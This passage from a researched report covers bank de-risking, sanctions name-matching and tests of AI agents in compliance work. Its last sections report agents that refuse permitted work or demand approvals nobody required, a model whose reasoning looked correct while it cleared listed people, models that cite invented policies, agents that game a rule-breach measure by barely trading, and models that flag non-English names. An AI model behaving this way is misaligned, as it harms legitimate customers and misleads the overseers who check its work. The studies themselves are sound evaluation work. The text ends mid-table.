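Replacement correspondents did not always last. Borchert, de Haas and colleagues surveyed 91 banks in 28 countries for *How the Withdrawal of Global Correspondent Banks Hurts Emerging Europe*. They found that the share that had difficulty getting US dollars, or could not get them at all, rose from 7% in 2013 to 26% in 2019. Some local banks turned to Russian correspondents instead. GTR's *The new iron curtain* reports that after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, banks in the former Soviet region that had relied on a Russian bank for dollars lost that route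 too.

### Who else lost access

*Understanding Bank De-Risking and its Effects on Financial Inclusion*, a joint study by Oxfam and the Global Center on Cooperative Security, lists money transmitters, non-profit organisations and foreign embassies, as well as respondent banks, among the customers that banks dropped. The US Treasury was most concerned about small and medium-sized money transmitters, non-profits in risky countries and foreign banks that send few payments through their correspondents, according to Family Wealth Report's *Compliance Corner* (2023).

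Good counts of these customers are scarce. GAO's survey of banks that served money transmitters is one of the few with a stated sample, but that sample is too small to estimate a national rate. For charities, there is plenty of testimony but no comparable figure.

When a bank drops a money transmitter, the people who lose most are often migrants who send money to their families. Rice and von Peter found that transmitters charge less than banks for these transfers, so migrants who have to switch to a bank usually pay more. In Somalia, remittances amount to more than a quarter of national income. As in the exporters' case, the bank's judgment of its customer harms people the bank has never heard of, in this case the migrants' families.

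More recently, banks abruptly closed the accounts of more than 20,000 individual American consumers within a few months, according to *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown* (Berry, 2026). Experts think the banks were responding to the Trump administration's immigration policies. If so, this would be a familiar kind of de-risking in response to a new rule, but the total does not show how many of those people were immigrants, or how many accounts the banks had good reason to close.

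Banks' targets change with the risks they perceive. An American Banker survey found that digital assets are now the largest area of concern for institutions that want to reduce their exposure (Ryan, 2026, *Banks are derisking balance sheets, cutting crypto, exclusive survey finds*). Reducing exposure can mean holding fewer such assets or dropping a product, as well as closing accounts.

### Rules or profits?

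The US Treasury published a strategy on de-risking in April 2023, after consulting more than three dozen banks, regulators, non-profits and others. It concluded that profitability is the primary factor in banks' decisions. Rosenberg (2023), the official who presented the strategy, added in *Remarks by Assistant Secretary Elizabeth Rosenberg at Multilateral Roundtable on De-Risking* that the cost of anti-money-laundering checks helps determine profitability, so the rules may have contributed to the withdrawals even where banks made them for business reasons. Treasury also listed reputational risk, unclear expectations from regulators and the burden of complying with sanctions as factors.

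Lawyers criticized the strategy. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Report Offers Weak Insight on Causation* (2023) mainly objects that it does little to explain causes, and Davis Polk wrote that it broke no new ground and played down the government's own role. The criticism is fair when applied to the headline finding, because the word "profitability" obscures how much of the cost comes from the rules.

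Surveys of banks have the same problem. In a Financial Stability Board survey cited by Rice and von Peter, about 40% of banks said they had ended relationships because of a change in business strategy. About a third had ended some that were no longer profitable "because of the required due diligence or other economic reasons", and 22% cited compliance or reputation. The answer about profitability doesn't separate the cost of the rules from everything else that affects profit.

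The local banks that lost correspondents gave more specific reasons. In the 2023 paper on the survey of 91 banks, the most common reason, chosen by 37%, was that the relationship brought in too little business to justify the cost of extra checks. Another 32% pointed to stricter enforcement, and only 3% to weaker demand from their own customers. The earlier brief gives 67% and 51% for the first two reasons, perhaps because it counted the answers differently. These banks were describing their correspondents' motives, and a bank with poor controls may prefer to blame the regulator. But they should know about demand from their own customers, so their answers make it unlikely that correspondents left simply because demand had fallen.

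We can partly separate the two explanations by looking at cases where only one factor changed. The BNP Paribas fine raised the cost of a mistake without changing what a respondent's account earned, and correspondents left faster. When interest rates rose after years near zero, correspondents could earn more on the deposits that respondents keep with them, although the rules were no looser. Bankers quoted in GTR's *EBRD takes on de-risking as Russian sanctions bite* expected this to revive the business, and one said their bank had already been able to expand. That is only an anecdote, but it fits the threshold formula.

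The pattern across countries also suggests that banks were reacting to more than small profits. Rice and von Peter found that the size of a country's market made little difference to the share of correspondents it lost between 2012 and 2018. Countries repeatedly named as high-risk by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the international standards against money laundering, lost a share about 20 percentage points larger than other countries did. Countries with more perceived corruption also lost more. Surprisingly, years under US sanctions had no clear effect of their own. The analysis is a simple comparison of countries, which they call preliminary, so it is better evidence of where the losses fell than of why.

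### Were the withdrawals justified?

Some of the banks that lost correspondents were clearly risky. Between 2010 and 2014, banks in Latvia and Moldova ran a scheme that moved at least $20 billion of illicit money to the United States and other countries. Moldova lost 56% of its correspondents between 2011 and 2016, and excessive caution is unlikely to explain all of that loss. The link between corruption and lost correspondents is also what one would expect if banks were assessing risk sensibly.

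Yet the withdrawals did not follow the wrongdoing closely. Latvia's banks took part in the same scheme, but Latvia lost only 14% of its correspondents over the same five years, about the average for the 17 countries in emerging Europe. By 2022 its loss had reached 51%. Correspondents may have been slow to learn what had happened or to give up a profitable business. Rice and von Peter raise another possibility, that banks put neighbouring countries "in the same basket". A country's losses would then depend partly on its neighbours' reputations.

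Even a justified withdrawal harms people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose 100 of a local bank's 20,000 customers are laundering money, and a correspondent bank drops the local bank for making no serious effort to find them. The decision may be right, since the correspondent can't identify the 100 itself, but it still cuts off 19,900 legitimate customers. Whether the correspondent over-complied depends on what the rules required and what else it could have done, such as limiting the size of payments or insisting on better controls, and can't be judged from the number of innocent people affected alone.

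The closure figures are even less informative, because they count relationships and accounts, and nobody checked which of the customers were legitimate. Most probably were, since launderers are rare, and criminals are unlikely to account for an average loss across thousands of ordinary exporters. But this is an inference from base rates, and nobody has measured the actual share.

It is also unclear how much crime the withdrawals prevented. Most countries that lost correspondent banks received more in remittances in 2018 than in 2012. Rice and von Peter suggest that some of the money may have moved to less regulated channels, such as informal cash networks and cryptocurrency platforms. If launderers moved there too, the banks reduced their own risk without reducing the crime, and made the crime harder for investigators to trace.

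### What greylisting does to access

The FATF can also put a whole country under pressure. Its "greylist" names countries with serious weaknesses in their defences against money laundering, and each agrees to a plan with deadlines for fixing them. Nigeria left the list in October 2025 after a two-year reform programme. According to *FATF Greylisting and Financial Inclusion*, a June 2026 paper from the British think tank RUSI, the main harm to ordinary people comes from the rush to get off the list. Governments and banks become very cautious to satisfy the assessors, checks become more expensive, and banks pull back from customers who are costly to verify, such as people without identity documents.

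The study draws on a detailed case study of Nigeria and interviews with experts and officials from other countries that have been on the grey list, including Pakistan, Kenya and the Philippines. This evidence can show how greylisting might shut people out, but not how many people are shut out. RUSI acknowledges that no consistent quantitative evidence directly measures greylisting's effect on access to finance in any country.

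The available figures measure capital flows and numbers of correspondent banks, not who could open an account. TechCabal's *Nigeria exited the FATF grey list* cites an International Monetary Fund paper that found greylisting reduces the flow of capital into a country by an average of 7.6% of national income. Foreign investors can pull out without any market trader losing an account. Rice and von Peter found that short spells on the FATF's monitoring list had little or no effect on the number of correspondent banks, in contrast to repeated designation as high-risk. This fits RUSI's view that the harm is mostly indirect.

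RUSI recommends that countries compare access to finance before and after greylisting. That comparison alone could mislead, because the share of adults with an account has been rising worldwide and reached about 79% in 2024. A greylisted country could record an increase even if greylisting had kept many people from opening one. A fair test would need similar countries that stayed off the list, much as Borchert and colleagues needed exporters in towns where no bank had lost a correspondent.

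## How do sanctions checks come to flag the wrong people?

Sanctions screening checks everyone individually, and it stops legitimate people because their names resemble a name on a list. De-risking instead removes a whole class of customers without examining any of them.

*Sanctions Screening*, guidance from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE), requires banks to screen customers before accepting them and at least daily afterwards, and to screen every payment before completing it. Banks may add stricter checks for risky customers but may not exempt safe ones. A customer whose name resembles one on a sanctions list can therefore set off alerts repeatedly.

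### From a name to a score

The software first cleans each name by putting it in a standard case, stripping out punctuation and expanding abbreviations, so that "Al-Amin Trading Ltd." and "AL AMIN TRADING LIMITED" become identical. It then calculates how similar the cleaned name is to each name on the list. If a score reaches the threshold the bank has chosen, the software raises an alert, which normally goes to a person for review.

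One common measure is edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one name into the other. Suppose the British charity's trustee is called Samir Khaled and the list contains a Sameer Khalid (both names are invented). Three edits are enough: change the "i" in Samir to "e", insert another "e", and change the "e" in Khaled to "i". The longer name has 13 characters, counting the space, so the similarity is

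1 − (3 ÷ 13) = 77%

Jaro-Winkler similarity counts shared characters instead. For names of this length, two characters match if they are the same and no more than five positions apart. Ten of the 12 characters in Samir Khaled match characters in Sameer Khalid, in the same order. The basic Jaro score averages three fractions: the share of characters in Samir Khaled that match, the share in Sameer Khalid that match, and the share of matches that are in the right order, where a swapped pair counts as one error.

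(10/12 + 10/13 + 10/10) ÷ 3 = 86.8%

Winkler's adjustment raises the score for names that begin with the same characters. For each shared opening character, up to four, it adds a tenth of the gap between the original score and 100%. Both names begin with "Sam", so the score rises to 90.7%.

At a threshold of 85%, a bank using Jaro-Winkler would flag the trustee, but a bank using edit distance would not. According to Allen and Hatfield, the search tool of the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) uses both methods and a third that compares how names sound.

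### What a lower threshold lets in

Here is how edit distance scores six customers against the listed Sameer Khalid.

| Customer | Edits | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Sameer Khalid | 0 | 100% |
| Sameer Khaled | 1 | 92% |
| Samir Khaled | 3 | 77% |
| Samir Khalil | 3 | 77% |
| Amir Khalid | 3 | 77% |
| Sara Khalid | 4 | 69% |

At a threshold of 90%, the check flags only the first two. If the listed man opens an account as Samir Khaled, the bank misses him. At 75%, the check catches him but also flags Samir Khalil and Amir Khalid. At 65%, it flags Sara Khalid too.

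Khaled and Khalid are two spellings of one Arabic name, while Khalil is a different name. Yet Samir Khaled and Samir Khalil get the same edit-distance score when compared with Samir Khalid, and the same Jaro-Winkler score, so no threshold on either score can separate them correctly. Allen and Hatfield found the same weakness when they tested company names and street addresses. On average, the older methods scored true variants of a listed name about the same as different names that looked similar. Language models may reduce this weakness.

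Other details about the customer can help. Kim and Yang (2024), in *Accuracy improvement in financial sanction screening*, describe a common Dutch practice in which the name makes up 70% of the score, and date and place of birth make up 15% each. The birth details earn points only if they match exactly. A customer who shares the listed man's exact name but neither of his birth details scores 70%, so a bank would flag him at a threshold of 70% but not at 75%. The listed man himself, under the spelling Samir Khaled, scores 84% if the bank holds his true birth details and 54% if it does not, so a bank with a threshold of 99% would miss him either way.

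The software has less information to check when it screens payments. The details CBUAE lists for payment screening include names, addresses, ships and the sender's free-text explanation of the payment, but not dates of birth. The charity's bank has the trustee's identity documents and can clear him in a minute. A correspondent bank that sees only his name on a payment has to ask for more information, hold the money or refuse it.

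### Transliterated and common names

Arabic, Russian and Korean names have no single spelling in the Latin alphabet. To catch a listed person under every plausible spelling, a bank needs a loose matching threshold, which also flags people whose names are merely similar. Edit distance makes this worse because it counts every letter change equally. Kim and Yang give the example of "Kim" and "Gim", which are one edit apart and can be the same Korean surname. But "Lim", a different surname, is also one edit from "Kim". One edit removes a third of a three-letter name's score, so short names need an especially loose threshold.

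Allen and Hatfield left personal names out of their test because OFAC's lists contain so many transliterated ones. Their results therefore don't cover the names most likely to get individuals wrongly flagged.

Even an exact name match can flag the wrong person if the name is common. Suppose one person in 10,000 has the same first and last name as a particular person on the list. A bank with a million customers would have about 100 customers with that name, and at most one would be the listed person. Raising the match threshold to 100% would not clear the others, because their names match exactly.

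### The car buyer on the "terrorist list"

In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a Nissan at a dealership in Dublin, California. The dealer ordered a credit report from TransUnion, one of the three large American credit reporting agencies, which carried an alert that his name matched one in OFAC's database. A salesman told Ramirez he was on a "terrorist list" and refused to sell him the car, so his wife bought it in her own name.

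This happened because TransUnion's software compared only first and last names, according to the US Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). Justice Thomas's dissent adds that the company had already lost a case over the same product, which had flagged Sandra Jean Cortez, born in 1944, as a match for Sandra Cortes Quintero, born in 1971. After that verdict, TransUnion required names to match exactly and began to call people a "potential match", but it still did not compare dates of birth. The stricter rule would have spared Cortez, whose surname differs by a letter, but it did not help Ramirez.

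Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with alerts in their files. TransUnion had sent the reports of 1,853 of them, including Ramirez, to potential creditors during the seven months the case covered. A jury found that the company had willfully failed to follow reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy, and awarded the class more than $60 million. An appeals court cut the award to about $40 million.

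The Supreme Court reversed that decision five to four, holding that only people who have suffered concrete harm can seek damages in federal court. The 1,853 qualified, because sending a third party a report that labels someone a potential terrorist resembles defamation. The other 6,332 did not, because nobody outside the company had seen their alerts during the period. The Court compared such an alert to a defamatory letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer. Only Ramirez could sue over the class's other complaint, the format of the letters TransUnion had sent them. The ruling was about who may sue, so it did not approve matching by name alone.

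Neither number measures how many people businesses turned away. Ramirez presented no evidence about what happened to the other 1,852 people whose reports TransUnion sent out, and some dealers and lenders may have ignored the alert. The class of 8,185 also leaves out people with false alerts who did not ask TransUnion for their own file in those seven months.

### Are more than 90% of alerts false?

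Articles on screening often repeat that over 90% of alerts are false. Kim and Yang state this in their introduction without data or a source. In the next sentence they cite a 2019 publication by the consultancy PwC and a 2020 work by Goethals and Decraemere, but only to show that experts are looking to AI for a solution. Nie and colleagues repeat a similar figure, over 95%, for rule-based systems. The claim seems to be an industry rule of thumb, and neither paper traces it to a count of alerts and their outcomes at a named bank.

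Still, at least 90% of alerts are probably false at most banks, because listed people are so rare. At the hypothetical bank with a million customers described earlier, more than about one customer in 860 would have to be on a sanctions list for the share of false alerts to fall below 90%. A bank would need unusual customers or a far more precise check to do better. The exact figure also depends on whether the bank counts alerts or the people flagged, since one customer can set off a false alert with every payment.

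A bank can block few legitimate payments even when most of its alerts are false, if reviewers clear most of the false ones. Kim and Yang report that global banks process more than 200,000 transaction requests a day. Suppose a bank flags 1% of 200,000 daily requests, and 1,980 of the 2,000 alerts (99%) are false. If reviewers release 99% of the falsely flagged payments, about 20 legitimate payments fail each day, or one in 10,000. If the bank rejects every flagged payment automatically, 1,980 legitimate payments fail, or about one in 100.

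Even the payments that reviewers release have to wait, and the wait grows whenever the team falls behind.

### Delays to humanitarian payments

Delay is also the most common complaint from aid groups. The best survey is *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits* (Eckert, Guinane and Hall, 2017), which covered a random sample of about 300 American nonprofits that work abroad. Two-thirds reported some difficulty with banks, including 37% that had transfers delayed and about 6% that had an account closed. The answers are self-reported, and the survey's publisher, the Charity & Security Network, campaigns on this issue. But the random sample makes the survey more reliable than a collection of complaints.

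A 2018 GAO report examined 18 humanitarian projects funded by the US government. On seven of them, the organisations running the projects had banking problems such as delayed or refused transfers, although only one said these had harmed the project. The organisations running 15 of the 18 projects had experienced such problems somewhere in their worldwide work over the previous five years. The sample is too small to give a national rate, but the government was paying for these projects, so its sanctions policy can hardly have been meant to stop them.

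Neither study shows how many of the delays began with a name match. A bank may also hold a payment because of its destination, missing documents or a correspondent bank's policy, and it often gives no reason. Both studies also predate December 2022, when the UN Security Council exempted humanitarian payments from its asset freezes and the US issued similar exemptions. These exemptions allow a reviewer to release more payments, but they don't by themselves reduce the number of alerts, because a name check doesn't cover the purpose of a payment.

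### When the match is correct

Better matching cannot help a customer whom the software has identified correctly. In February 2025 President Trump signed an order authorising sanctions over the work of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people in The Hague for war crimes and other atrocities. By that December the US had put eight of the court's judges and three of its prosecutors on OFAC's list. Any alert about them is therefore accurate, but that doesn't settle whether a particular bank has to act on it.

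The order froze the officials' property in US jurisdiction and barred financial dealings with them (JURIST, 2025). Nicolas Guillou, a sanctioned French judge, told journalists that the core of the order is a ban on American people and companies providing services to a sanctioned person or receiving services from one (Euronews, 2026). The ban reaches far into Europe because Visa and Mastercard are American, and international systems carried two-thirds of card transactions in the euro area in early 2024, according to European Central Bank figures reported by Agence Europe.

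Some European banks went further than the ban required. Beti Hohler, a Slovenian judge, told members of the European Parliament that a European bank she had used for decades said it would close her account the day after the US put her on its sanctions list. She also said that banks may reject euro transfers between two European banks, with no American connection, because they automatically refuse payments to and from sanctioned people. Justice Info reported her remarks in the article *Living with US sanctions means living in constant uncertainty*.

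| What happened | Who acted | Did the US order require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal cut officials off | US companies | Yes |
| Guillou lost his Visa card | His bank | In effect, because Visa could not serve him, but the bank could still have kept his account open |
| Hohler lost her account | A European bank | No, unless the account involved a US person or US dollars |
| Transfers in euros failed | European banks | No, if no US person took part |

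Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for legal scholars, makes the same distinction. It calls it over-compliance when a bank in the EU that is not directly subject to the sanctions closes a listed person's account because it fears for its American business. European law left banks free to choose, because the EU's Blocking Statute forbids European firms to comply with foreign sanctions only if those sanctions are listed in its annex. Al-Haq's *Defending Justice* (2025), a brief by a Palestinian human rights group, argued that the EU could add Trump's order to the annex. In November 2026, Reboul's *The Clock Is Ticking* (2026) was still urging the European Commission to use the statute.

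The banks' fear has some basis, however. According to Al-Haq, the order also threatens sanctions against anyone who assists the court in investigating Americans or US allies. A bank might think the US government very unlikely to punish it over one judge's current account. But if the account earns €50 a year and losing access to dollars would cost the bank €1 billion, the bank is better off on average closing the account whenever the yearly chance of punishment exceeds one in 20 million. The bank knows who the judge is but is unsure what the US government will do.

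The evidence is fairly consistent, but it comes mainly from the officials themselves, and the banks have not given their side. Courthouse News covers a report in which several officials describe blocked transfers and closed accounts outside the US, and the prosecutor Karim Khan says a bank froze his ex-wife's account because he sent her a payment for their children. She was not on the sanctions list. We can't tell whether the law required any part of the bank's response without knowing which bank it was.

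On 9 October 2026 the US put the International Criminal Court itself on its sanctions list. Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) reports that the Treasury also issued four licences, one of which permits activities necessary to maintain the court's operations for 180 days, until early April 2027. A bank that stopped handling the court's ordinary running costs before then would be refusing business that the US still allows. Gore-Langton's *ABN Amro caught in crossfire amid ICC sanctions* (2026) reports that the court's Dutch bank, ABN Amro, could face heavy American penalties if it continues to serve the court after that. A refusal would then be much harder to call over-compliance, even though ABN Amro is not an American company. The Dutch foreign minister has called finding a solution "challenging", according to The Hague Insider's *The Hague races to secure ICC payments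 as US sanctions deadline looms* (2026). On 2 December Amnesty International USA (2026) warned that the court could soon lose basic banking services and called on the EU to give it access to the European Central Bank.

### The case for broad matching

American law gives banks a strong reason to match broadly. OFAC can impose a civil penalty on a company that unknowingly dealt with a listed party, and does not have to prove the company was careless. In 2025 the maximum penalty under the main sanctions statute was the larger of $377,700 and twice the value of the transaction. OFAC's enforcement guidelines treat a good compliance programme as a reason to reduce the penalty, so a bank that screens broadly gains some protection even when it misses someone.

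Narrow matching can miss a listed name because of a trivial difference. In 2019 Apple paid OFAC about $467,000 to settle a case over payments to a listed Slovenian software company. The list gave the company's name as "SIS d.o.o.", Apple's records had "SIS DOO", and its screening tool did not match the two. That mismatch was accidental, but listed people also have good reason to vary their names on purpose, and changing one letter is enough to defeat an exact match.

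Missed matches also harm people other than the bank. Allen and Hatfield point out that weak screening makes it easier for people who threaten national security to move money. Kim and Yang consider a missed match more serious than a false alert. When they added language-processing techniques to a simple screening program in an experiment, it found more of the listed names but also raised more false alerts, so its overall accuracy fell. They still recommend giving priority to catching listed parties.

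Some of the evidence for this view is weaker than it looks. Kim and Yang cite penalties of €775 million against ING and €480 million against ABN Amro to show what is at stake in screening. But they say ING was penalized for failing to prevent money laundering and terrorist financing, and ABN Amro for keeping suspicious clients, so neither figure shows what a bank pays for missing a name on a sanctions list.

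The argument is also a better justification for flagging people than for refusing them. A bank that sets a loose threshold, compares dates of birth and releases most of the flagged payments will catch nearly as many listed people as if it had refused everyone it flagged. Such checks are difficult for a correspondent bank that has only a name and a few minutes to decide. TransUnion, by contrast, could have checked birth dates and other identifiers that credit agencies routinely use. In the Cortez case, the appeals court called its failure to compare available birth dates "reprehensible".

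## Do AI agents refuse or flag legitimate cases more than the systems they replace?

In published tests, language models flag fewer legitimate customers than name-matching software does. But the models are worse than older machine learning at judging suspicious transactions unless they have good evidence. Many also treat a deposit as foreign merely because the sender has a non-English name. Most of the tests compare agents with software, not with the people who review alerts at banks, so it is unclear whether replacing those people with agents would lead to more wrongful refusals.

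### Matching names and addresses

Allen and Hatfield, who work at the Federal Reserve Board, tested whether language models are better than matching software at telling variants of a listed name from lookalikes. They took 260 names of organisations and 429 street addresses from OFAC's sanctions lists and compared each with an identical copy, a plausible variant, a lookalike and an unrelated entry. For example, "ABC Int'l Limited" is a variant of "ABC International Ltd.", while "A&C International LLC" is a different company. This gave 2,756 comparisons for each model, half of them true matches.

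The models scored each pair from 0 to 100, and pairs that reached a set threshold counted as matches. Across thresholds from 80 to 95, the four larger models, which included Claude 4 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, produced on average 92% fewer false positives than the best of the older methods and found 11% more of the true matches. Four smaller models cut false positives by 80% and found about as many matches as the larger ones.

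The gain in matches depends on how well a bank has set up its existing software. The models found 40% more matches than the average older method on raw text. Standardising abbreviations, so that "Ltd" became "limited", reduced that gain to about 17%, and a method that chooses among several matching formulas reduced it to 11%. The models still produced far fewer false positives in every comparison.

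At the hypothetical bank with a million customers, a 92% cut would reduce false alerts from 9,999 to about 800. Precision would rise from 0.9% to 10.6%, so almost nine in ten alerts would still concern the wrong person.

A bank also might not get the full 92%. GPT-4o wrote the lookalikes and variants used in the test, and the names and addresses came from ten countries that use the Roman alphabet, such as Ireland, Spain and the United States. Allen and Hatfield note that the most common languages on OFAC's lists include Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi. The test also left out personal names, so it did not cover names like that of the British charity's trustee, which is both personal and Arabic.

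The models were also far slower. The larger ones took about three minutes to make 400 comparisons, which the older methods finished in seven milliseconds. Allen and Hatfield therefore propose keeping the old software as a first filter and sending only uncertain pairs to a model, which cut the running time by 45% with no loss of accuracy. In that design, any pair that the old software scores above 98 counts as a match without going to a model, so a customer who shares a listed person's exact name would still set off an alert.

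A bank might also find a language model harder to adjust than ordinary matching software. Most of the models' scores were below 10 or above 90, so moving the threshold from 80 to 95 barely changed which pairs they matched. A bank would probably have to change the model's instructions or replace the model to make matching more or less cautious.

### Clearing alerts about people

The test closest to a compliance department's daily work comes from a researcher at a Turkish bank. At most banks, a first-level reviewer compares each flagged customer with the sanctions-list entry, then dismisses the alert or passes it to an investigator. In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026) gave that job to three open-weight models, which a bank can run on its own computers.

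The test used the real British and EU sanctions lists and 12,200 synthetic customers. Of these, 1,200 were listed people, some with Turkish spellings of Arabic names or typing errors, and 11,000 were not listed. A written policy required the models to have clear evidence before dismissing an alert, either a date of birth that conflicted with every date on the entry or a name that was different and not just another spelling. For comparison, a fixed rule applied the policy's date test exactly but could not judge whether two similar names were spellings of the same name.

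| Method | Legitimate customers sent to an investigator, per 1,000 screened | Listed people wrongly cleared, out of 1,097 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass on every alert | 135.5 | 0 |
| Fixed rule | 24.4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 16.9 | 21 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 7.0 | 24 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.6 | 17 |

The models erred towards leniency, even though the policy required them to pass on any alert they could not clearly dismiss. Gemma sent 7 legitimate customers to an investigator, compared with 298 under the rule, but it also cleared 17 listed people whom the rule would have stopped.

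None of the three models passed Huyut's preregistered safety test once faulty records were excluded. To pass, the data had to show that a model missed at most two percentage points more listed people than the rule did. All three passed at first, but Huyut then discovered that 21 of the synthetic listed customers had dates of birth that conflicted with the list, because of a mistake in the program that created them. The rule had correctly dismissed those it saw, but the analysis had counted them as misses. Without those customers, the rule missed nobody.

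Each model tended to make a different mistake. DeepSeek treated small date discrepancies as conflicts, which was against the policy. Gemma mostly mistook variants of a name for different names. In 17 of its 24 misses, Qwen assessed the name and date correctly but cleared the person anyway, so a supervisor who read only its reasoning would have found nothing wrong.

The reduction in false alerts would probably be smaller at a real bank. All 298 legitimate customers whom the rule sent on shared a listed person's date of birth and had a similar name, because Huyut built them that way. Few real customers match on both, and a simple comparison of dates would clear nearly everyone else. Judging names matters more when the date of birth is missing, as it is when a correspondent bank screens a payment, but the test gave one for every customer.

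The matching software that raised the alerts missed more listed people than the models that reviewed those alerts. It found only 69% of the listed people who appeared under Turkish spellings of Arabic names. If models can clear false alerts cheaply, a bank could loosen the matching threshold and catch more listed people without delaying more people who aren't listed, as long as the models rarely clear a true match.

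### Judging suspicious transactions

An alert from a transaction monitor is harder to resolve, because there is no list entry to compare the customer with. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) compared several ways to decide which of these alerts to investigate. It used synthetic data, including 20,000 alerts from a statistical model fitted to a bank's confidential records. For every 100 truly suspicious alerts, its precision and recall figures work out as follows.

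| Method | Suspicious alerts escalated | Harmless alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds | 78 | 355 |
| Language model alone | 60 | 134 |
| Machine learning on each alert's features | 66 | 91 |
| Machine learning on the network of transactions | 71 | 83 |
| Language model with retrieved evidence | 73 | 76 |
| The same, with added checks on its reasoning | 75 | 67 |

The answer depends on what the bank used before. If it replaced fixed thresholds with a language model, it would escalate far fewer harmless alerts but miss almost twice as many suspicious ones. If it replaced a trained machine-learning system with a language model, it would escalate more harmless alerts and miss more suspicious ones.

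On its own, the language model had only a summary of the alert and some of the transactions, whereas the two machine-learning systems had been trained on thousands of past alerts. When it was also given policy documents, the customer's profile and similar past cases, it slightly outperformed both. Much of the original gap was therefore probably due to missing information rather than poor judgement.

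Working alone, the model also cited policies that did not exist in the bank's documents, at a rate of 14%. Retrieved evidence lowered this rate to 5%, and the added checks lowered it to 2%. A busy reviewer may wrongly turn a customer away because of an invented policy.

*ReguSim* (2026), a simulation of financial trading with built-in rules, also found that the best language models performed worse than a conventional detector trained on the same kind of evidence. Some of its agents placed trades themselves, and those with a low rate of rejected orders sometimes traded very little. Such an agent would have scored well on a measure that counted only rule breaches.

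Newer agents gather much more evidence themselves. In *AMLBench* (2026), a benchmark built on real cryptocurrency crimes, GPT-6 Astra used 48 rounds and 354 calls to investigate the theft from the exchange Bybit. The result for a language model working alone may therefore be a poor guide to how a current agent would perform. But the Bybit investigation started from a known crime, while most bank alerts involve innocent customers. A long search gives an agent more chances both to clear such a customer and to find something that looks odd.

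### Searching for bad news

Banks also look for press reports that link a customer to crime, a check called adverse media screening. Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026), in *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance*, built an agent that does this. It retrieves the top ten web results for a name. A language model scores each page on how likely it is to describe the right person, how negative it is and how risky the reported activity is. The model then gives the person an overall score from 0 to 1.

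With three models, the mean score ranged from 0.015 to 0.029 for people with no known connection to crime, and from 0.73 to 0.863 for people under US sanctions. Politicians and other holders of public office averaged less than 0.09. That is a good sign, since an overcautious system might treat public office itself as a warning.

However, the legitimate customers in the test were easy to clear, because the "clean" group consisted of prolific computer scientists, whose search results are mostly about research. A harder case would be a customer who has almost no web presence and shares a name with a convicted fraudster, so that nearly every result is about the fraudster. Chernakov and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can confuse people who share a common name. They also used only English-language sources, and they compared the three models with one another, not with the keyword searches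 that the agent is meant to replace.

### Do non-English names attract more flags?

The clearest evidence of unfair flagging comes from mortgage lending. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models as assistants to loan officers, who ask questions about an applicant's bank statements. When the answer was a list of transactions, the models tended to list too many. Gemini 3.1 Pro included at least one transaction that didn't belong on 36.7% of these questions and never left out one that did. GPT-5.5 listed too many on 34.7% and too few on 1.3%.

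The researchers then added deposits to the statements, varying only the sender's name, and asked the models which deposits "could be of foreign origin". They used ten personal names for each language, made from common first names and surnames. The table gives the share of deposits that each model listed as possibly foreign.

| Model | English names | Spanish and French names | Arabic, Hindi and Chinese names in their own script | The same names in the Latin alphabet |
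|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 100% | 23% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 35% | 100% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Average of all seven models | 16% | 46% | 92% | 53% |

The last column matters most in practice, because American bank statements rarely show names in Arabic or Chinese script. The models differ widely in that column. GPT-5.5 reacted to the script but not to the names themselves, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed every transliterated name and many English ones.

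The question's wording partly explains this, since almost any deposit "could" come from abroad, but it can't explain why the models applied that broad reading to some names and not others. Toles and colleagues also had the models rate their confidence in each entry. Among the entries with the highest rating, the average gap between English and non-English names fell from 58 to 33 percentage points, and for GPT-5.5 it disappeared. A good part of the gap therefore came from guesses that the models rated with less than the highest confidence.

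A flag here is not a refusal, but the loan officer would probably ask where the money came from, and an applicant named García would have to produce a letter that an applicant named Smith would not. An agent could be worse in this respect than the system it replaces, because a simple rule that looked only at the type of transfer would have treated every name alike.

The payment method mattered too, though less consistently. Low-paid migrant workers often send money home through informal transfer systems, such as the South Asian *hawala*. Gemini was 23 percentage points more likely to list a transaction when its description named one of these systems than when it named a foreign payment app, while Claude was 7 points less likely.

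An earlier experiment on immigration decisions found much less bias. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) varied applicants' stated nationality, among other details, and most countries made no statistically significant difference to the models' choices, although the models favoured some more privileged groups. One of the models was GPT-3.5, which is now very old. The two results may be compatible, because developers train models not to discriminate by nationality, and a nationality stated on an application form is much more conspicuous than a surname in a list of deposits. This is only a guess, since nobody has yet tested both versions on the same model in the same task.

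### Refusing permitted tasks

Most research on over-refusal tests whether a model declines something its own user wants. In a compliance department, the user is the bank, and the person who loses out is someone else. The mortgage assistants gave the loan officer more than the officer needed, to the applicant's detriment, without refusing anything. General tests of over-refusal are therefore most relevant when wrongly refusing the user also harms that other person, for example when staff ask an agent to release a legitimate payment and it declines.

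*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most detailed of these tests. Agents did office tasks in seven fields, including finance, in conversations that averaged about 15 turns. In some conversations the user made only permitted requests, while in others the user gradually steered the agent towards a prohibited action, perhaps by claiming that a manager had already approved it.

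The researchers sorted each conversation into one of five outcomes: the agent completed a permitted task, correctly refused a prohibited one, carried out a prohibited one, or refused a permitted one (over-refusal), or a technical failure left the case unresolved. Over-refusal included demanding an approval that the policy did not require.

| Model | Refused permitted tasks | Carried out prohibited tasks |
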